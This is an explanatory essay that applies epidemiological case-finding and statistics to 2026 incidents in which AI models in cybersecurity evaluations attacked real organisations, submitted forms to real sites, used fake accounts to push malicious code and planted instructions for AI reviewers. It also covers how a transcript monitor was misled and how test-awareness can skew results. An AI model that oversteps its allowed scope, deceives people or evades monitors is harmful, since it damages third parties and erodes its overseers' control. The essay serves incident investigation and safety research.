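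Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups them into three incidents. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise built by Irregular, an outside firm. These exercises require a model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and the connection was open.

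In the incident with the most serious impact, which spanned four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it before the library removed it. One of those systems leaked login credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

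Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the search began, before it knew what had happened. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27, but had reached only two of the three when it published its findings on July 30. Neither had noticed anything, so a surveillance system that relied on victims to report would have missed both cases.

Anthropic had not noticed either, although the earliest of these runs dated from April. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If Anthropic had read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six.

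The victims' systems may also hold evidence of other cases. Opus 4.7 found user accounts at the company it attacked that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. An investigator could try to match each account to a known run. An account with no match would point to a case that the search had missed, perhaps at another developer.

### The transcripts that the first search missed

In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff came across a set that the July search had left out. These runs also had internet access, and one contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It then broke into another organisation's systems and read one person's personal information.

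Anthropic explained on September 9 that it had relied on AI agents for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The mistake was in deciding where to look, as when outbreak investigators read every chart at three hospitals but miss the patients at a fourth. At OpenAI, too, the gaps in the evidence were discovered because outsiders were going to use it.

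Anthropic then scanned a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. The set included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, records of training exercises, and logs of subagents, which are copies of a model that handle part of a larger task. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

### Screening in two stages

Anthropic had 481 million transcripts, too many to read closely, so it screened them in two stages. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. Doctors do much the same when they give a cheap test to many people and a more expensive one only to those who test positive.

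The first stage reduces false alarms as well as saving money. Suppose the second stage wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless transcripts. Running it on 9.2 million transcripts would produce 920 false alarms, which a team of people could check in a few weeks. Running it on all 481 million would produce 48,100.

The drawback of using two stages is that each can miss cases, and the second never receives the cases the first discards. If the first stage catches 90% of incidents and the second catches 80% of those it receives, the whole process catches 72% (0.9 × 0.8). The first stage should therefore be loose, like the suspected tier of a case definition. Searching for any sign of an outside address is a sensible choice, since a model can hardly attack a real company without reaching it, but this search would still miss a run whose transcript did not show the connection.

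Using Claude for the second stage is riskier. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which also uses a Claude model to read transcripts, would have caught the first three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. It would probably also have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm.

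The scan of 481 million transcripts found both incidents, so it was less easily misled, but by then Anthropic knew what to look for. An AI reader is most likely to miss an attack when the attacking model treats its own actions as harmless throughout.

### Which runs could have become cases

Six runs in 141,006 is a rate of about 4.3 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 9.3 if the runs are treated as independent. The real uncertainty is greater because four of the six were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same company.

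A bigger problem is the denominator. The table adds the January run, bringing the total to seven, and shows the effect of changing the denominator. The last row is invented.

| Denominator | Runs with a break-in | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 runs in the July search | 6 | 4.3 |
| About 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 7 | 0.0015 |
| 2,000 runs with a working internet connection | 7 | 350 |

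The rate in the second row is nearly 3,000 times lower than in the first, although Claude had not become any safer. Most of the added transcripts came from work in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. The unit also changed, because a run that uses subagents can produce several transcripts.

A model in a properly sealed environment cannot attack a real company, even if it would do so given a connection. Counting such runs in the denominator is like calculating the attack rate of Legionnaires' disease among everyone in Pennsylvania, most of whom were never exposed. To estimate how likely Claude is to attack when it can, an investigator needs the number of runs that had a working connection. The July disclosure does not give that number. The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained access.

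Even among connected runs, the risk probably varied. In three of the four incidents, Claude had failed to reach its target or to find the hidden data before it turned to outside systems. OpenAI's agents also mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved. An investigator should therefore calculate separate rates for solvable and unsolvable exercises. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they run it.

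### What finding the same four incidents proves

The wider scan found all four known incidents, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 40% to 100%. That range is valid only if the four were typical. Three of them had turned up within a day in July, so they may have been the easiest to find.

Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two independent searches, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose hospital records list 20 patients with a disease, laboratory records list 15, and 10 patients appear in both. The hospital records include 10 of the 15 patients in the laboratory records, or two-thirds. If they also include two-thirds of all patients, the true total is about 30.

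By the same reasoning, a second search that finds exactly the same four incidents as the first suggests that none is missing. But the method works only if the cases one search misses are no harder than other cases for the second search to find. Anthropic used AI to read transcripts in both searches, so both could easily have missed the same incident.

Reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage discarded would hardly help. If staff read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 472,000 missed incidents. A better test would be to plant copies of the known incidents with the most obvious clues removed and count how many the scan finds.

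Investigators could also compare the transcripts with network logs, which show which computers a test environment contacted and do not depend on what a model wrote about its own actions. METR and Redwood Research did something similar at OpenAI when they traced messages on the agents' board back to the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly.

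### Visa applications and a false murder tip

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request, but government officials soon identified two.

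Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a Claude model sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department through the public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised any of the department's systems. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the model submitted them after practice environments failed to load.

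The other was the Philadelphia Police Department. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It used a form on a page about an unsolved murder to send the police a tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms.

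The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. That prevented any harm, but it also meant a detective was unlikely to ask who had sent the tip.

The White House's AI task force said that Anthropic had discovered these incidents in late September. The table lists the delays for all the incidents.

| What Claude did | When | Anthropic found it | Anthropic told those affected | Made public |
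|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth break-in (early Opus 4.6) | January | August | After finding it | September 9 |
| First three break-ins | April at the earliest | July 24 | July 27, though it had not reached one by July 30 | July 30 |
| One visa application | May | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
| False murder tip | July 18 | Late September | By October 9 | October 9 |
| 19 visa applications | August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |

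Philadelphia police called the delay in reporting the fake murder tip unacceptable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) puts the delay at two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The first visa application went unnoticed for about four months, and Anthropic then took one or two weeks to tell the State Department. Faster detection would have saved far more time than faster reporting. Still, Anthropic had taken only three days to send its first notices in July.

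All these forms predate the September 9 report on the scan of 481 million transcripts. The scan either did not cover the runs that produced them, or covered them but did not pick them out because it was looking for something worse. Either way, the finding of no other incidents "of similar or worse severity" did not rule out milder ones. CDC's count of vaping injuries also left out milder cases after it dropped patients who had not been hospitalised.

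Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. The White House task force responded that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the task force did not specify any penalty.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic blamed the first three incidents more on operations and the test harness (the software that runs a model during a test) than on an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The company argued that Claude had been told it had no internet access and had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, which was arguably reasonable. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real.

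By August 31, Anthropic had added two alignment problems to its explanation. On September 9, it conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. It now attributes the attacks partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed each result the model had received during its attack, without the surrounding context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the attack the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

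The researchers also restarted the attack from just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, and made it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of replies in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked only because it mistakenly believed the target was not real, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. When the model was told unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, it did not publish by its original route, although in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to publish.

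Opus 4.7 had a different problem, because it knew that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission. Anthropic replayed its decision with several kinds of added evidence:

| Evidence added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
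| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

These results partly support the July explanation. None of the original instructions specified which systems Claude could attack, and a clear instruction would probably have prevented this incident. But a person is expected to ask for permission before breaking into a real company, and in the replays the model questioned whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

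The research model's decision to stop was weak grounds for optimism, because the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time when Anthropic replayed that moment. In July, the company had warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents but still described the pattern as consistent with newer models behaving better.

Later simulations do not show steady improvement either. In an exercise that could be completed only by going outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The older Opus 4.7 did so in 22%, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These percentages are probably too high, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior and a model could correctly conclude that it was in a simulation. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is more informative, and an open network connection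 cannot explain it because all the models faced the same scenario.

Anthropic's training decisions may explain some of the gap. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on deliberately impossible tasks, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior.

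The July judgment was therefore wrong about Mythos 5 and incomplete about the other two models. A sealed network would still have prevented every incident. Each incident required both an open connection and a model that would attack, just as the 1976 outbreak required a contaminated cooling tower and susceptible people. The fourth incident fits the operational explanation best, because that model tried to give up eight times.

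The explanation investigators choose also affects where they look for more cases. If the only problem was a badly configured cybersecurity exercise, they can stop after checking similar exercises, but if the model is reckless, they need to search its other work too. Mythos 5 tried to get out of its closed environment in 59% of runs simulating ordinary software and data tasks, so Anthropic was right to widen the search beyond cybersecurity.

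### Searches by other developers, and METR's review

Anthropic asked other AI companies to review their own records. OpenAI had already traced its agents' unauthorised messages back to May. It disclosed a similar pattern of agents escaping closed environments in September, according to Cross.

Case counts from different companies will mean little unless each publishes its search method, because a company that searches carelessly will miss cases and appear to have safer models. Anthropic has given the number of transcripts at each stage and examples of the signs it searched for, and it admitted that its first search was incomplete. To compare results fairly, other developers would also need to know the exact criteria, the number of runs with a working connection, and how many planted cases the scan could find.

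Irregular was conducting its own investigation, which could be especially useful because all four break-ins happened in exercises Irregular had built. If other developers used the same exercises, Irregular's records might show whether their models had attacked anyone, much as a supplier's delivery list helps health officials trace contaminated food to other shops.

By September 9, Anthropic had also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but the two sides can extend it, and Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it considers necessary. These terms are considerably better than those METR and Redwood had at OpenAI.

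In a general proposal on July 28, METR had set out the questions such investigations should answer and the access they might require. For case finding, access to the whole archive matters most. If METR can read only the transcripts that Anthropic selects, it can check the company's account of the four break-ins but can't determine whether there were others. Anthropic also planned in July to let METR run the models involved, which METR had been unable to do with OpenAI's research model.

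## Replaying an incident to test its causes: the UK AI Security Institute case

Like Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models, replayed an incident to find out why a model had attacked real people. The incident had happened in AISI's own tests, and AISI published its results in October 2026. Outbreak investigators can rarely run such an experiment. In 1976, for example, they could not have sent the Legionnaires back to the hotel lobby with the cooling tower switched off to see whether they still fell ill.

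### The July incident

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents in a cybersecurity test had been acting against real people and organisations since July 25. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which a real attacker would have, so they had not needed to escape. AISI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

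XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on capture-the-flag exercises in two simulated networks. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to get in by permitted means and turned to a software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. Another developer spotted and warned about the malicious code, and the maintainer never approved the change. AISI (2026) concluded that the incident had caused no real-world harm, so it would count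 as a near miss under some definitions.

AISI also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for signs of similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### What 43 runs can distinguish

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. The true rate under these conditions is unlikely to be as low as 1 in 20 or as high as 1 in 2, but it could easily be 1 in 8 or 1 in 3.

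GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 3%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 15%. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 2% of the time. This is fair evidence of a real difference, provided AISI gave both models the same mix of challenges. Smaller differences would be very hard to detect. If Anthropic halved Mythos 5's rate to about 10%, AISI would need roughly 170 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

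These intervals allow only for chance and treat the runs as independent, but the runs all came from the same two challenges and had an open internet connection and disabled filters. In some runs, AISI's instructions also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of its 10 runs with this mistake. Another 10,000 runs would give a more precise rate for this test, but would not show how often Mythos 5 attacks strangers in ordinary use.

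### How AISI replayed the attack

A long task can produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software has the model periodically summarise its work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used this feature to restart the GitHub attack. They edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, then let a model continue from the edited version for up to 50 turns. Another AI model wrote realistic replies to the first model's commands, based on the original transcripts, so nothing reached the real internet.

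The researchers kept the task, the general instructions and the stage of the attack the same. They varied the model and used up to 16 clarifications to change the summary's information about the maintainer. Some of these stated that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people. Others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation.

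AISI tested nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16 in steps of two. It ran each model 25 times at each level, for a total of 225 runs per model and 2,250 across the ten models. At the levels in between, the researchers chose the clarifications at random so that the results did not depend on one particular selection.

Even the runs with no clarifications differed from the July incident. Mythos 5's own summary had used words such as "persona", which wrongly implied that real people were part of the exercise. The researchers replaced these words in every condition, so they could not measure how much the original wording had contributed.

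### Telling the model that its target was real

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. AISI replayed the incident to test whether this mistaken belief explained the attack, as Anthropic had done for the malicious package.

Adding clarifications did not change how often Mythos 5 continued the attack, and with all 16 it did so in all 25 runs. In a separate arm, the researchers asked the model about the situation instead of letting it resume the task. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An investigator who only interviewed Mythos 5 would have predicted that it would stop.

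With 25 runs, the true rate could be as low as about 86%, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one. The starting point also made a reduction harder to detect. By then Mythos 5 had set up an account and posted a misleading message to the maintainer, and the summary listed further attacks among its next steps. A model that is almost certain to continue may become slightly more reluctant without any change in the results. AISI could have learned more by also restarting the run earlier, before the model had chosen a target. XenoSpectrum's account of the October findings supports this, reporting that models that recognised the harm early attacked less but almost never stopped once an attack had begun.

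A direct order had a much larger effect. When AISI added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs, or 12% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 30%). That rate is still alarming given the explicit prohibition, although Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an order would normally appear in the main instructions, not in a summary.

The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in motivated reasoning, the same bias that Anthropic found in its own incidents. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, relied on a project file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many programmers do. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. Mythos 5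 made invalid arguments more often than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

All the invalid arguments pointed towards a simulation, which Järviniemi and colleagues regard as a sign of bias. But the maintainer was a real person, and a reader checking for errors is less likely to object to a weak argument for a true conclusion. Their stronger evidence of bias is that, as its attack went on, Mythos 5 became more convinced that the maintainer was simulated. In 18 of the 25 runs they examined, an AI reviewer judged that what the model had seen suggested the maintainer was real.

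The theory fits less well with the finding that Mythos 5 continued even after a clarification that the malicious change could not lead to the hidden data. If the model was continuing only to finish its task, the clarification should have discouraged it. It may have reasoned its way to the conclusion that the attack would help anyway, and its answers during the replays did shift toward that conclusion. It may also have been following the plan in the summary. AISI could separate these explanations by deleting the plan from the summary and leaving the facts in place.

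Across all ten models, the model continued the attack in 42% of replays, either by preparing further steps or by carrying them out. If Mythos 5 continued in nearly all of its 225 runs, the other nine averaged about 36%. Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's newer models, never attacked. Two other newer Claude models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, often did, even in conditions where they acknowledged the harm when asked. These models were resuming an attack that Mythos 5 had started, so the results do not show how often they would start one.

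### Anthropic's parallel assessment

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day, October 23. It examined the GitHub run in detail, reviewed the other eight Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, and compared Mythos 5 with other models. The review showed that the GitHub attack was not a single lapse. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the eight runs the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and that in five it planned for an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions to influence the reviewer.

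Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the fake accounts as "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic considered the incident about as serious as the one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, although this time the model had tried permitted methods first.

The two assessments agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer Claude models attacked much less. This agreement is weaker evidence than if the teams had worked separately, because they shared and discussed their findings throughout. AISI also used Anthropic's Opus 5 to classify every model's replies, including Opus 5's own, which carries the same risk of bias as METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI.

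### Why newer models attacked less

The replays all began from the same moment in one run. To find out whether the behavior was more general, AISI used 100 invented cybersecurity challenges that it had developed for a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes that test. Each challenge began with a summary of many failed attempts to solve it, so the model was already stuck. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

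| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
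| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows both show 0%, but GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring. It mostly refrained because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might attack if the target were easier or it were more capable. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

Anthropic suggests that better training may partly explain why its newer models misbehaved less than Mythos 5. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they detected that they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often.

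A model that identifies its surroundings as fake may attack more freely than it would in a real environment, so the test overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may hold back if it detects that researchers are checking whether it will misbehave. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. AISI therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay analysis, and the model's 32% result may be too high.

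An attack can do harm even when the model believes its surroundings are fake, because models sometimes believe this during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that one of its models showed signs of this belief in 0.76% of internal use.

Simple arithmetic shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose Opus 5 is as prone to attack as Mythos 5, at 60%, but never attacks when it recognises a test. To bring its overall rate down to 1%, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs:

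60% × (1 − 0.983) ≈ 1%

Besides searching the models' reasoning, AISI asked each model afterwards what the challenge was for. Mythos 5 said it was a test of alignment in 45% of its answers, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Neither measure shows how often recognising a test changed what a model did, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it, or work out the challenge's purpose only when asked. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's audits, in which investigators also examined the models' internal activity. Recognition of a test appeared to influence a choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. If recognition influenced the models about as often in AISI's challenges, it would explain only part of the fall, but those challenges may have been easier to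 recognise. Better training may well account for some of the improvement, though nobody has measured how much.

cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often its models recognise a test but hardly anything about how this changes their behavior. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would be a start, but the two groups may differ in other ways. A model that reasons more carefully, for instance, may be more likely both to notice the test and to refuse to attack.

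An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could take the same 100 challenges and randomly add or remove clues that reveal the test. If the newer models attack more when the clues are missing, then recognising the test makes them attack less. AISI has built a more realistic test environment for this kind of problem, which imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company (described on its website). Anthropic could go further and suppress the models' internal activity associated with recognising a test, then see whether the attacks return.

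The training explanation needs a separate test. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only the unreleased one to accept failure on impossible tasks. Running both through AISI's replays would show whether this training reduces attacks. It would isolate the effect of the training much better than comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 5.5, which differ in many other ways.

### What a replay adds to a case-control study

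Without replays, AISI could have compared the nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong with the 34 that did not, as in a case-control study. Suppose that 5 of the 9 had faulty instructions, compared with 5 of the 34 (only the totals are real). The odds ratio would be (5 × 29) ÷ (5 × 4), or about 7, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.4 to 37. The association also would not prove that the instructions caused the failures, since the runs with faulty instructions might all have used the harder challenge.

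A replay removes both problems. Investigators choose which runs get the faulty instructions, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. They can also repeat each condition hundreds of times and test combinations that never occurred in July, such as correct instructions with a warning about third parties. Epidemiologists get evidence this good only from a randomised trial, which they cannot ethically run on a suspected poison.

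However, a replay requires the model, which the developer controls. METR and Redwood Research could not replay the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model. AISI's access also depends on companies. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, though it included the model in the October experiments.

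Investigators also cannot fully recreate the original environment. In July, Mythos 5 was dealing with real websites and a maintainer who could answer in unexpected ways. In the replays, a second AI model simulated both for at most 50 turns. A model may behave differently when the simulated replies are slightly wrong, and it may recognise that they are simulated. Newer models seem to be better at recognising simulations, which is a problem because investigators will want to know whether a repair has worked on those models.

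### When the tester is also the site of the incident

AISI was in an uncomfortable position because it was investigating its own work, like a hospital that investigates an outbreak on its own wards. It had designed the test, opened the internet connection, switched off the filters and written the faulty instructions. It also discovered the incident and led the search for the causes.

In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny, AISI acknowledged that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour." According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and, by October 1, had tightened its control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs tests.

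AISI's October experiments, though, concentrated on the model. They varied what Mythos 5 knew about the maintainer but kept AISI's instructions the same, including the advice "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". That advice is ordinary for a puzzle, but it could have encouraged a model that had run out of permitted options to look for forbidden ones. AISI could have replayed the run without this sentence, or with a rule against touching anything outside the two networks. These experiments would have required few resources, and other testers would have learned from them how much of the problem they can prevent by writing better instructions.

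AISI published its instructions, the edited summary and all 16 clarifications, with private details removed, so another team with access to the models could repeat much of this work. It is also giving METR the transcripts and the relevant access for an independent review.

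## What AI incident databases can and cannot detect

OpenAI and AISI began investigating after someone noticed an event, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. Health agencies also run surveillance systems, which can reveal problems nobody is looking for. The closest equivalent for AI is a few public databases, which rely mainly on news coverage.

### How an event gets into a database

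Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Before admitting an incident, editors must identify a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, and some harm or near miss. They also need at least one adequate source, but they do not establish whether its allegations are true (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*).

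The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out AI incidents and hazards and summarize each, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

A third collection, the AIAAIC repository (short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also takes submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares AIAAIC's definition of an incident with those of the other two.

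| Database | Size | Events that could have caused harm but did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents numbered up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026 | Incidents, if something outside the AI system prevented the harm |
| OECD monitor | About 17,048 incidents and hazards in September 2026 | Hazards, which it labels separately |
| AIAAIC repository | More than 850 entries in 2022 | Incidents, if they became public |

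The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, but it does not contain ten times as many harmful events. In September 2026, its entries included a bank chief executive's warning about job losses, a security forum in Beijing and an argument about whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. Another entry combined the attack on Hugging Face with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. An investigator who used the monitor as a line list would count two separate events as one case and include several rows that described no harmful event.

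Databases also label incidents by type so researchers can follow one kind of harm over time. The AI Incident Database hosts several labelling schemes, but its editors have not applied any of them to every entry. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes an attempt to label every entry under five schemes using language models. The researchers tested eight models against two expert reviewers, because a trend in privacy incidents, for example, is only as reliable as the labels.

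### Near misses and repeated failures

Wei and Heim (2025) write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They count near misses as incidents. The AI Incident Database does too, but its editors usually exclude cases where a built-in safeguard worked as designed, a restriction that matters for frontier models. For example, they count it as a near miss if a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

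By this test, AISI's GitHub incident should qualify, since the developer who spotted the malicious code had no part in the AI system. An agent that tried the same attack but was blocked by its closed environment probably would not. The guide also excludes most failures that stay inside testing. This keeps the database from filling with software bugs, but it leaves out blocked attempts that could give the earliest warning of a real attack.

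Events without a victim can still enter the AI Incident Database as "issues", a category that McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) describe in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. The editors had a backlog of submissions about risks that had not yet led to a specific event. The OECD's "hazard" category is similar, but so broad that it includes both an attack stopped at the last moment and an air force's plan to buy drones. The laws that require companies to report incidents use narrower definitions than any of these databases.

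Database editors also have to decide whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. In the AI Incident Database, they attach every report of the same event to a single entry, including later lawsuits and official inquiries. If the same system causes similar harm again for similar reasons, editors can record a "variant", or create a new incident if combining the two would hide something important. They can also list a whole scam campaign as one incident and add a separate entry for a notable episode within it.

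One entry can represent very different amounts of harm. Discord's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users counts as one incident, and so does one family's loss of money to a scammer who used a fake picture of their dog. The OECD monitor, by contrast, is likely to list one event more than once if coverage continues, because it adds articles to an event for only four days. Sidhu and colleagues consider how to count repeated failures an open problem.

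Mengesha and colleagues ran into both difficulties when they searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Instances of harm those entries describe, as a language model estimated them | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching US entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
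| Separate individual cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |

The estimate in the second row jumped because two of the 2025 entries described large numbers of conversations or chatbots rather than individual people. One covered OpenAI's figures on suicidal users. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles from the 77 entries in the OECD monitor, three cases remained. Depending on the row, a reader could conclude that the problem had tripled in a year or grown by a factor of many thousands.

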